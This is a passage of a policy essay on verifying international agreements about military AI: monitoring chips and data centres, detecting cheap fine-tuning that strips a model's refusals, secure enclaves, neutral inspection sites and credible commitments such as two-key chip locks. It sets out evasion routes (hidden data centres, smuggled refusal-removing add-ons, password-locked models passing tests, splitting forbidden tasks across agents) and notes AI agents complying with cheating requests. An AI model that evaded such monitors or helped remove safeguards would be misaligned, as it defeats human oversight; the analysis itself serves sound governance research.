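| Intelligence | States spy on one another | Third parties find the results hard to verify |

Baker and colleagues designed each of the six layers so that a full version could verify compliance by itself. Using several layers helps because they fail in different ways. If each layer missed a violation half the time, and the failures were independent, all six would miss it only one time in 64. The three technical layers are not ready, and the researchers expect that states could get around them until research advances much further. The other three need little new technology.

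A small realignment is a problem for several layers at once, though, so their failures would not be independent. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If inspectors could use power meters to account for 99% of them, which would be very good, 72,000 chip-hours would remain unexplained, while the fine-tuning run in the earlier example used two chip-hours.

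The verification layers that rely on people are also less effective, because removing a model's refusals can take just one expert with a few chips, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers than a big secret project would.

### MIRI's low-trust design

Cankaya's design is meant to work between hostile states using existing equipment. Monitoring devices sit on the network links that connect a group of perhaps a few hundred chips to the outside world. They compute fingerprints of all the data that passes and send only the fingerprints to the inspector. The owner must keep the data or be able to reproduce it.

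Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random, and the owner must produce the matching data inside a closed-off set of computers in its own data centre. These computers confirm that the data fits the fingerprints, repeat the computation the owner claims to have run, and check whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was allowed. The inspector's computer withholds the owner's reported answer from the fast chips that repeat the work, so a sabotaged chip can't copy it. Computers belonging to the owner, the inspector and a third party must all agree before any result leaves the building.

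So the owner commits to its records without knowing which ones the inspector will choose. The inspector can also recheck old records with better software, much as it could search a sealed copy of the weights again every year.

If the owner can't produce data that fits the fingerprint, it has failed the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the owner may have lied about the model, or there may be a technical fault. Cankaya leaves the two governments to agree in advance on how they would investigate.

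The design relies on deterrence, so it does not have to catch every violation. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret should hold back when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

The threat of detection works well against ordinary arms-control violations. But a government that expected a decisive strategic advantage might value that advantage more than it feared any penalty the rest of the world could impose. Even certain detection would not deter it then, though it would still give the rival a warning.

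Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and invites readers to find its mistakes. The target is a system that states could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1%. Some parts don't exist yet. Researchers have built a filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but not in the simple, fixed form that a treaty would probably need. It is also unclear whether taps would work reliably on the fastest links inside a data centre. Large training runs use many groups of chips, so monitoring them would require either those taps or a much larger perimeter.

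### Catching the retraining or catching the use

Systems built to find huge training runs would probably miss a realignment. Shavit's snapshots wouldn't capture it, the power meters couldn't detect it, and it uses far fewer chips than RAND's threshold of thousands. MIRI's design is better in principle, because it records every job that sends data in or out of the monitored group, however small. But the inspector checks only a random sample of jobs, and that sample is very unlikely to include one short fine-tuning run among millions of other jobs.

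Large-scale use of the altered model is easier to catch. If it handles 1% of the requests in a monitored data centre, and the checks can tell it apart from the approved model, about 300 random checks will expose it with 95% probability. Running thousands of copies for months on weapons research would also take enough chips to cross RAND's threshold. A rival should probably fear this kind of use most, since a state seems unlikely to gain a decisive advantage from a handful of conversations.

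Live checks provide less assurance against the grid attack. If one request in a million goes to the altered model, 10,000 checks have about a 1% chance of finding any of them. The owner could also avoid monitored chips altogether. Running a model requires much less communication between chips than training does, and Shavit notes that people can run a trained model on consumer graphics cards, which his system deliberately does not monitor. Live checks also find a violation only after it has happened, perhaps after the attack.

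The owner would find this harder if the weights could never leave the monitored building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping them there with strong security and watching the building closely. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power line, to below a few kilobits per second. A model the size of R1, with 671 billion weights, takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Smuggling it out at one kilobit per second would take about 170 years.

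Smuggling in a 50-megabyte add-on that removes refusals would be much quicker, taking less than five days through the same channel, although the live checks would then apply to its answers. Confinement only helps if it begins before anyone has copied the model.

### Showing that nothing else exists

An inspector checking the claims about behaviour, goals, identity and stability has a model to start from. For the completeness claim, that no other capable model or version exists anywhere in the owner's control, the inspector has no such starting point. Finding another model would disprove the claim, but it remains unproven however many searches find nothing, because a model could always be hidden somewhere not yet searched. Publishing training records doesn't help much either, since, as Shavit observes, a company that discloses records of its large runs has not shown that it didn't also train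 something else.

In practice, inspectors would look for the hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect secret data centres or forbidden training runs. A state can use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs records and financial intelligence. Three others, inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers, require consent. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, depend on agreements about how manufacturers build the chips.

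Wasil and colleagues also give a way to evade each of the five unilateral methods. An owner could hide a data centre from infrared cameras by building it underground and pumping its heat into a lake or the sea. It could also put the data centre inside a power station to mask its electricity use, buy through shell companies, use old or home-made chips, and involve few people. Wasil and colleagues expect a combination of methods to cover the gaps in each, but they don't estimate how likely this is to succeed.

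*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. An owner can spread a training run over many small sites, but Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later visit a random selection to confirm that the registered owner still has them. However, hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation by then, and governments may be unable to find many of them. A training run small enough to use only these missing chips can go unnoticed.

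Inspectors also can't track a model just by tracking chips. A copy of the weights stored on a drive uses no electricity and gives off no heat. It could sit in a safe for years, and inspectors would have nothing to detect until someone loaded it onto chips.

An inspector can show that one machine contains no hidden model. Cankaya describes filling its memory with random data and asking for randomly chosen pieces. If the machine had kept something else in that space, it would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere and would answer too slowly. Clearing the working memory of a whole group of chips this way would take tens of minutes, and clearing the drives would take hours. But this only works on machines the inspector knows about.

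An inspector could realistically support only a weaker claim, that the owner has no undeclared group of chips above a certain size. The value of that assurance depends on what the owner could do with a smaller group. If the limit were 1,000 chips, the owner would need almost six months to secretly pretrain the 50-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, but could retrain a hidden copy of an existing model within an afternoon.

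## Inspecting a model without exposing its secrets

An owner whose model is safe may still refuse inspection, because the more closely inspectors study the model, the more they learn that could help their own government copy it, sabotage it or build a better one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) treats this conflict as the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. Monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's arming to show that the state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Vaynman's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, published by the Belfer Center, explains that the information inspectors need can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

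In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that the severity of the conflict between inspection and secrecy depends on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors see beyond what they need to check, and how much the rival's spies already know. If the spies have already found everything an inspection could expose, the inspected state reveals nothing new by agreeing to one. At the other extreme, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use information about his security services to attack him.

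### What inspectors could take home

| What the inspector sees | What it helps to check | What the inspector's government could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Behaviour | Prompts that make the model fail |
| The weights | Hidden goals | The model itself |
| Training data and code | Where a hidden goal could have come from | The owner's methods, and any state secrets in the data |
| Records of chip use | Identity and completeness | How fast the owner can expand its computing, and which sites do military work |

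An inspection meant to reassure a rival government could arm it instead, because an inspector who copies a model's weights leaves with the model, which a missile inspector can't do with a missile. The rival could then run the model and, judging by the open models described earlier, remove its refusals for a few hundred dollars.

A model's weaknesses pose a different problem, because the inspector's job is to find them. Suppose an inspector finds a phrase that makes a military model misread its orders. The phrase belongs in the inspection report, but the inspector's army could also use it in a war. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The inspector would learn which vehicles the owner's forces might fail to spot, under the pretext of a treaty test.

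Searching for hidden goals makes it even harder to protect the owner's secrets, because a rival that wants a better search usually needs to see more of them. The auditor built by Egler and colleagues, for example, caught far more attacks when it also had the fine-tuning data.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the problem feeds on itself. An owner that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, so they remain unsure whether it is complying. Politicians at home cite their doubts and demand more access, which makes the owner more afraid of spying. Better analysis software does not necessarily help, because it can extract more secrets from the same records. An owner has to consider what a rival might infer from stored inspection data with the tools of ten years from now. (The sealed copy of the weights that both sides could search again every year would raise the same worry.)

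### Two cases from nuclear arms control

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but permitted its SS-25. The two had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call the missiles externally identical. Their warheads differed, and inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

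Inspectors could settle the treaty's question from the reading, without opening the missile to study its design. Harack and colleagues add that work on the treaty's verification equipment began years before the two governments signed. Anyone who wants a similar instrument for AI would have to start work on it well before the negotiations.

It is unclear what such an instrument would measure. Fujimoto and Benz point out that experts could check the neutron readings against an objective standard, whereas no method of reading a model's internal activity yet gives results that AI researchers would generally accept as conclusive. Retraining can also change a model after the inspectors leave, whereas a missile stays the same. Even with a perfect detector for hostile goals, inspectors would need to take a new reading every time the owner might have retrained the model.

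In the other case, the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed in early 1963 to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, but the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection.

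Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings from seismology. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would find the test 3% of the time and seven would find it 7% of the time, but no calculation can show that one of these rates is enough and the other is not.

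Opponents of the ban also had a real technical argument, which was that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that suited them. Opponents of an AI agreement could make similar use of the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, even though nobody has shown that the more troubling proof applies to large language models.

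The comparison fails because a tremor gives inspectors a time and place to investigate, while two hours of fine-tuning on one chip produce no signal a foreign government could detect. Inspectors with a quota of seven visits a year would have to guess when and where to use them. Governments might also repeat the 1963 compromise by agreeing to monitor large training runs, which are fairly visible, but not realignment.

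### A private computation, step by step

Models do have one advantage over warheads. A computer can process a secret file, release a short answer and then erase everything else. The usual method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The industry calls this confidential computing, and recent AI chips from Nvidia, the leading designer, support it. Tinfoil (2026), a company with a commercial interest in the technology, describes how an outside auditor and a developer could use it. Adapted to a treaty, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

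1. The owner and the inspector agree on the program that will run the test, and both read its code.
2. They load the program into the enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. Both sides check that the signature is valid and the program is the one they agreed on. This step is called remote attestation.
3. The owner sends the weights in encrypted form, so that only this enclave can read them. The inspector sends the test questions in the same way.
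4. The program puts the questions to the model and grades the answers.
5. The enclave releases a signed record and deletes the rest.

The record could have this form:

record = Sign(H(program), H(weights), H(test), result)

As before, H is the hash function that computes a fingerprint. Fingerprinting the test as well as the weights stops either side from claiming later that the questions were different.

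The inspector needs to keep its test questions secret too, partly so that the owner can't train the model on them. Another reason is that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, as Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification*.

A test that returns only yes or no reveals at most one bit. A million such results total 125 kilobytes, far too little for an inspector to smuggle out the weights of a large model. But the answer to the camouflage question is only one bit, so limiting the amount of information released does not protect the owner from a well-chosen question.

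### The pilot

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, December 2024) describes a trial of this kind. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it, conducted the trial with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. They ran a small AI evaluation in secure enclaves on cloud computers. According to Harack, the participants could inspect one another's code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing that data to one another.

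Harack thinks the approach could be applied at scale today, which may be right for a regulator and a company that want to work together. But the pilot tested whether the method was practical among three organisations on good terms, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if one party were a hostile state. Harack himself thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets.

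OpenMined has since claimed, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that it used its software on a far more capable, commercial system. The US government's CAISI has described a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both AI developers and the owners of test data.

### A data centre that both sides verify

If either the model's owner or the inspector houses the computer that runs the test, that side's engineers can access it. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the two states build, guard and monitor together, preferably in a third country not closely aligned with either. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both states agreed.

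The owner would keep training and running models at home, where equipment that both sides had checked would record fingerprints of the data. Later, the owner would send the encrypted files to the neutral centre. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the fingerprints, run the inspector's tests, give both sides the result and delete the files. MIRI's design puts the same work in a closed-off room in the owner's data centre. A neutral site makes it harder for the owner to tamper with the tests, but the owner has to let its weights leave the country.

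Files might also leave the neutral centre. Harack and colleagues suggest encrypting these with keys from both governments, so that neither could read a stolen copy alone. Each government might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory without asking the other, in case someone attacked the building. The host country could still seize the centre by force, but using several centres in different countries would make the two governments less dependent on any one host.

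When results are too ambiguous to leave to software, the two governments could send in human assessors, but nobody can erase an assessor's memory afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an assessor report only one bit per judgement, if necessary by raising a flag that observers can see from far outside the building. Assessors might also have to agree not to work for any state or leading AI company for some years afterwards. In the most sensitive cases, they might have to live in isolation for years, which the researchers think would rarely be workable.

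They believe construction could plausibly begin immediately, perhaps in an existing building. But they also say the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that the future of AI verification depends heavily on whether such a centre is feasible. They estimate that nobody could verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres today, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort.

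### Hardware that both sides can trust

Remote attestation depends on the secret key in the chip, and both sides have a motive to break into that chip. The inspector's government might want to steal the weights. The owner might want the key so that it could sign a passing result for a test that never took place.

Current hardware was not designed to withstand attacks by rival governments. For example, Harack and colleagues note that confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper chips is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack writes that it might be foolhardy to bet that today's systems would hold if the United States or China tried hard to break them. Experts also do not believe that any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

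Who makes the chips also matters. A Chinese inspector who relied on an Nvidia chip would be trusting an American company, and an American inspector would have the same problem with a Huawei chip. Inspectors could watch the chips being made, but leading chipmakers would resist because their production methods are among their most valuable secrets.

Checking the finished chip is no easier, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and there is no known way to image them all without destroying it. In theory, engineers could photograph each layer and strip it off to reach the next, but the other chips would remain unchecked because nobody can prove that two chips are identical. Random sampling works if a cheat has to alter many chips. But if one altered chip among 10,000 is enough to leak the weights, inspecting 300 at random this way has only a 3% chance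 of finding it.

Harack and colleagues would therefore avoid having to trust the fastest chips. These would run the model inside an enclosure, and simpler equipment would record or control everything that passed in and out. Inspectors can examine a single-layer chip of an older design under a microscope, or the two states could manufacture one together. Alternatively, the owner, the inspector and a third party could each install a recording device, and an alarm would sound if the fingerprints disagreed. Teams might develop such equipment in months, whereas new features in AI chips would take years to spread. No one yet knows whether chips simple enough to inspect could keep up with the traffic in a large data centre.

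The two sides would also have to watch for later tampering. They could check the equipment when it was installed, seal it, and surround it with cameras and other sensors. They could also send each device a coded challenge every few seconds, which it could answer only with its secret key. If someone removed the device, the answers would stop, unless they had already copied the key.

Sensors can also be used for spying. Someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it even when confidential computing is on. Averaging the measurements over longer periods protects the owner but makes brief tampering harder to notice.

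Combining safeguards should help, as with RAND's layers, provided that they fail independently. Two safeguards that use chips from the same factory might not.

### What a signed result proves

If the hardware works and nobody has tampered with it, the inspector knows that the agreed test ran on weights with a certain fingerprint and that the model passed. How much this reveals about the model's goals depends entirely on the test. A password-locked model could pass every test in the neutral data centre, and the signed record would still be genuine. If a search misses most hidden goals in a laboratory, running it in an enclave won't make it find more.

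An inspection inside an enclave might well find fewer problems than an open one. An AI auditor in the enclave could still follow up clues in the training data, as Egler's auditor did with the cipher, but the inspector would see only its verdict. If that verdict is "suspicious", the inspector can't tell a real discovery from a false alarm without seeing the answers behind it, and the owner can deny that anything is wrong.

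The owner also needs some control over the tests so that it can keep out questions like the one about camouflage. But the inspector can't prove that a hidden test is harmless without showing it, and an owner that has seen the test can prepare for it. Harack and colleagues do not claim to resolve this deadlock. They suggest that the inspector declare the purpose of each test, and that programs from the public or from neutral states check whether the hidden content fits the declaration. A hostile inspector could still design a test to pass any check it knew about, and the checking programs would also need to be verified.

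An owner can refuse a test that it considers a cover for spying. If the test looks harmless to everyone else, the refusal will count against the owner, but the inspector still won't know whether the owner was protecting a hidden goal or a military secret.

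## Commitments not to change a model later

Suppose an inspector has found no hidden goal in the model, confirmed that the owner's machines run the inspected weights, and somehow become satisfied that the owner has no other capable model. The rival government still has to decide whether the owner will change the model later, and it can't learn this from the weights. The owner's choice will depend on what its leaders want next year and what they would lose by acting on it.

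A promise is credible if others have reason to believe that its makers will keep it even when breaking it would benefit them. Patell and Guest apply political scientists' work on credible promises to a broad promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. Training away a model's refusals would be an easy first step towards breaking that promise, so most of their analysis also applies to the stability claim.

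### Power and intentions both change

A government that promises today not to change a model would have to keep that promise after becoming much more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A government's behavior while other countries can still harm it is weak evidence of how it would behave after they lose that ability. Penalties would also deter it less, since a $100 billion fine that would hurt today might hardly matter to a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

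They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. Standard models of signalling give each state a fixed type, here either restrained or aggressive. Real governments change leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps because domination has come within reach. Let p be the chance that a restrained owner turns aggressive before it gains a decisive advantage, V_B the rival's loss if the owner then uses that advantage, and c the cost to the rival of a preventive war. Waiting costs the rival p × V_B on average and fighting costs it c, so it holds back only if

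p ≤ c ÷ V_B

If the rival thinks that losing its independence would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, it can accept at most a 10% chance of a turn towards aggression. If it puts that risk at 5% a year, the total is 9.75% over two years, which is just low enough, but 14.3% over three, and the rival would do better to strike. The numbers are invented, but they show why a rival that expects to catch up soon is easier to reassure. The calculation also assumes that the owner is certain to gain the advantage. A rival that doubts this can accept a higher chance of aggression.

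### Paying to be believed

A state can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal. In the table, V is what an aggressive owner would gain by exploiting its advantage, m is the cost of the signal, and zero is the payoff from ordinary peace.

| Signal | Example | Owner's result if it breaks the promise | Owner's result if it keeps the promise |
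|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a cost that falls due only on breaking the promise | A public pledge, with a loss of reputation for breaking it | V − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost: paid now, whatever happens later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | V − m | −m |
| Installment cost: paid later, whatever happens | The upkeep of a military base in an ally's country | V − m | −m |
| Reducible cost: paid now and recovered by keeping the promise | Assets left with a third party | V − m | 0 |

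Sunk and installment costs are the same whether or not the owner later changes the model, so they can't affect that choice. An aggressive owner would accept them, because it gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, and would then attack when it was ready. For instance, spending heavily on making models obey their rules doesn't make retraining them any less attractive. Developers also want obedient models for their own reasons, which weakens the signal further.

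With tied hands or a reducible cost, even an aggressive owner keeps its word if m is at least as large as V. The signal usually doesn't reveal the owner's intentions, because both types would send it. It reassures the rival by making the promise too expensive to break. (Patell and Guest find an exception: an aggressive owner would decline to send the signal if it preferred an early war to holding the advantage and leaving it unused.)

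A penalty large enough to deter a government from breaking such a commitment is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seems to gain. Foreign governments can punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need those dealings. A breach also damages a state's reputation only if someone notices it, and a short fine-tuning run may well go unnoticed.

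Reducible costs don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the owner could place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its word. But if the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, the owner can wait until then to break it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips as collateral, in an arrangement that could last indefinitely. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. It is unclear how many chips would be enough, and a sufficiently powerful owner might take them back by force. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts as collateral, since AI would not make those more plentiful.

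A penalty could also be automatic, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres when it detects that their owner has launched a first strike. Under a milder version in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. For a promise not to change a model, the trigger would have to be a change in the weights, and the owner would want to be very sure that a faulty sensor or forged signal could not set off the penalty.

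Domestic rules can slow a government's change of mind, which helps a little with the type shift problem. Patell and Guest suggest a public procedure for changing a model's rules, audits whenever someone removes a safeguard, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force. These rules would need careful wording. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI attack on a power grid might take minutes and involve no soldiers, so similar wording might not cover it.

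What Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee would make the harmful act impossible instead of disadvantageous. Their example is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It would have to detect whether an attack was under way, and each side would have reasons to fool it. A weapon that disables itself inside certain borders is easier to build and to agree on, because it only has to detect its own location. For an AI model, a foreclosure guarantee would be a refusal that nobody could train away, and no known method produces one.

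### Missiles aimed at the ocean

States have exchanged promises before about weapons they could quickly re-aim. On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that their countries would stop targeting strategic nuclear missiles at each other by 30 May. They would no longer operate their nuclear forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries", according to the text in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994).

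The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, describes how the United States took its strategic missiles off their targets. Three of the four types held no targeting information. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference, so crews set it to a patch of ocean. Either country could restore the old targets within seconds to minutes.

In January 1995, Russia's missile commander, General Igor Sergeyev, told American television that he could retarget and launch his weapons from his war room, "most in a matter of minutes". In testimony to the US House of Representatives, *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*, Waller (1997) contrasted that remark with American officials' public claims. A month before Sergeyev's remark, the national security adviser Anthony Lake had said that Russian missiles no longer targeted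 American cities or citizens.

Nobody could check the pledge either. According to The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, outside observers were not allowed to confirm the new settings. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* reported that some Russian military and political analysts had doubted from the start that verification was possible. Even an observer who inspected a missile's computer would have learned only where the missile was aimed at that moment.

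Defenders of the agreement valued it for other reasons. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997) reports their argument that it symbolized better relations, while critics said it had no practical military significance. The White House (1994) presented it as the result of talks on strategic stability and mutual confidence. It also offered some protection against accidents, because if the Russian government lost control of a missile during a crisis, the missile would not have an American city as its target.

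The United States and China made a similar pledge in June 1998, but it required no change on the American side. Days later, the Pentagon said that American forces had not aimed at any country since 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*.

Retraining a model takes longer than retargeting a missile, but an owner that has kept an unrestricted version only has to load it. The protection against accidents that comes from not aiming missiles at a rival would carry over to models, at least in part. A model that refuses by default to attack a foreign power grid is less likely to attack one because of a mistaken order or a rogue officer who has no access to the weights.

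When the United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at each other, neither country's survival depended on the pledge. Each could still retaliate after a surprise attack, even if the other had broken it. A government that fears a rival will use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage fears losing that ability to retaliate, so it would need much stronger assurance from a promise about AI than either country needed in 1994.

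### Several versions of one model

An owner may not need to change a model if it already has a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are versions of one model with different safeguards. In 2025 the company introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and said they refuse less often when working with classified information. The contractor Scale AI sells Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's open model, and advertises that its training data included the law of war.

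An owner can have legitimate reasons to keep several versions of a model. An intelligence analyst, for example, needs answers that a public chatbot should not give. But each version gives the owner a way around its promise not to change the model, so an agreement would have to list every version and specify who may use it. Fingerprints of the weights can't be used to distinguish versions that differ only in their filters.

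The developer may not be the one who decides which restrictions apply. In 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic permit any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

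A rival could be somewhat reassured that a private company publicly resisted its own government. But the government was able to punish the refusal, and it had other suppliers. The disputed limits were also terms of use, which the two sides could rewrite without changing the model's weights. Neither limit would have ruled out a human-directed cyberattack on a foreign power grid. A rival that trusts a developer's restrictions therefore also has to trust the government that might override them.

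### Writing the promise into the model

Some developers publish a model specification, a document that describes how they intend a model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a principle of respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has promised in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers could then use RLHF and similar methods to train models to follow the specification. Patell and Guest think adding the principle would send a useful signal even if American officials could easily get around it, and a stronger signal if removing it required a formal procedure.

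A specification states how a developer intends its model to behave, and a rival would want evidence that the model follows it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan points out that a developer can rewrite the document without changing the model. A developer is also unlikely to publish something it wants to hide, such as a secret loyalty in the model. Chan wants developers to report test results for every behaviour in the specification, along with serious violations after release. He concedes that pressure to show good results could lead developers to make their promises vaguer or leave out the difficult ones.

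He also suggests that chips could sign a statement of the standing instructions a model is running under, so that outsiders could compare them with the published ones. Changing these instructions can greatly alter a model's behaviour without retraining it. In July 2025, for example, an unauthorised change led xAI's Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments.

Sovereignty is a vague word, and officials could disagree about whether reading a foreign ministry's emails violates it. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes tying a model to a more exact text, a particular treaty. An AI agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse to do anything that breaks the treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent would look up the relevant clauses, interpret them, and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if that chance was above an agreed limit.

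Because AI can read very long documents, the treaty could be far more detailed than usual, with separate rules for individual military bases or submarine cables. It could name the power grids that no agent may attack. The two governments could also set up a tribunal to decide what unclear clauses mean, and the agents would follow its rulings.

Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press. The proposal responds to the danger that a merely loyal AI agent would do neither. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. If agents reliably refused forbidden orders, inspectors would have less need to monitor officials' instructions to the agents, and so would see fewer secrets.

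Clever agents or their governments might still find loopholes. Unless the text explicitly covers AI agents, an agent could reason that the treaty binds only states. A government could give the forbidden task to agents in a department outside the treaty's scope. Or it could divide an attack between several agents, so that one maps the grid's network, another writes the code and a third delivers it, and each concludes that its own part is legal. Maas and Olasunkanmi say that today's agents are probably still too brittle and unreliable for their scheme, which is meant for more capable future systems.

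Even if treaty-following agents worked perfectly, each side would still need to know that the other's agents were treaty-following and stayed that way, as Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge. They suggest comparing the weights in use with an approved model, checking the training data, and measuring energy use to spot long computations that do not appear in an agent's written reasoning. Agents might also have to connect regularly to a certified server, which could compare random samples of their legal judgments with those of an independent agent.

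They suggest that such a server could lock certified models against changes, but do not explain how. The server can only supervise agents that connect to it, so it would miss a retrained copy running elsewhere. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe their framework as a self-executing commitment, but it holds only as long as the owner chooses to keep using the treaty-following version.

### Locks with two keys

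Nuclear weapons already have locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. Patell and Guest see these locks as some evidence that states can credibly lock a weapon. However, the locks restrain individual officers, not the military as a whole. To restrain the owner's whole government, the rival would have to hold one of the keys.

For AI, the lock could be in the chips. Before loading a model, each chip would compute the fingerprint of its weights and look for signatures from both governments:

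run the model only if Sign_owner(H(weights)) and Sign_rival(H(weights)) are both valid

A retrained model has a new fingerprint, so it would not run on these chips until the rival had signed that fingerprint. The owner could still retrain the model in two hours but would need the rival's permission to use the result. If the weights were also encrypted so that only locked chips could read them, a stolen or hidden copy would be useless on any other chip.

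Such a lock would have to cover everything loaded with the weights, and withstand tampering by an owner who keeps the chips in its own buildings and has years to work on them. Patell and Guest discuss a related idea, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which chips enforce agreed rules on what AI systems may do. They quote an estimate that the technology may take several more years to develop. Many unlocked chips are already in use, and encryption would achieve little if the owner had kept an unencrypted copy of the weights.

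The escrow arrangement could be a cruder way to prevent unapproved changes. If the only readable copy of the weights were on chips in a neutral country, the host could check each new version before allowing it to run, and switch the model off after a breach. But a military that used the model for defense would be reluctant to let a third country switch it off in wartime.

A second key also gives its holder bargaining power. A rival could refuse to sign a harmless update until it got a concession on trade or territory. Patell and Guest raise the more general worry that once the United States can make convincing commitments, adversaries may press it to accept demands that go well beyond respect for their sovereignty.

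### When the locked model is wrong

A commitment not to change a model also makes its faults harder to fix. Suppose that, after both governments have signed, the owner discovers that a certain phrase makes the model ignore its operators. The owner can write a fix in a day, but needs the rival's approval to use the fixed model. The rival might suspect a trick, or might prefer the owner's model to stay broken. If the fault made the model dangerous to everyone, the delay could harm both countries.

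Patell and Guest also warn that a method for locking in an AI system's conduct indefinitely would work equally well for badly chosen or malicious principles. A government that could make a system permanently respect sovereignty could also make it permanently obey the government's current leader.

One way to loosen the lock is to let the owner shut the model down alone and require the second key only to start a changed version. This would limit the damage from a fault, but it might leave the owner without a working model. The owner could then run an older version that both sides had already approved, provided it did not have the same fault.

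Allowing the owner to make changes that only add refusals is risky, because it is hard to tell which changes do only that. In experiments by Bakman and colleagues, a single update with harmless data made a specially prepared model unsafe.

The lock could also expire on a date by which the rival expects to have caught up. An aggressive owner could wait for that date, as it could if assets were due back from escrow on a fixed date, but the rival would have had time to strengthen its position.

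The tribunal in Maas and Olasunkanmi's scheme could correct some of the agents' behavior without retraining them. If the agents misread a clause, the tribunal could issue a new ruling that changes how they behave. But whoever can correct the agents this way can also loosen their restrictions, so the rival would have to watch the tribunal's membership as closely as the weights.

### The next model

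Even a perfect lock covers only the models that exist when the two sides install it, and developers replace their models often. A locked model might also help build an unlocked successor.

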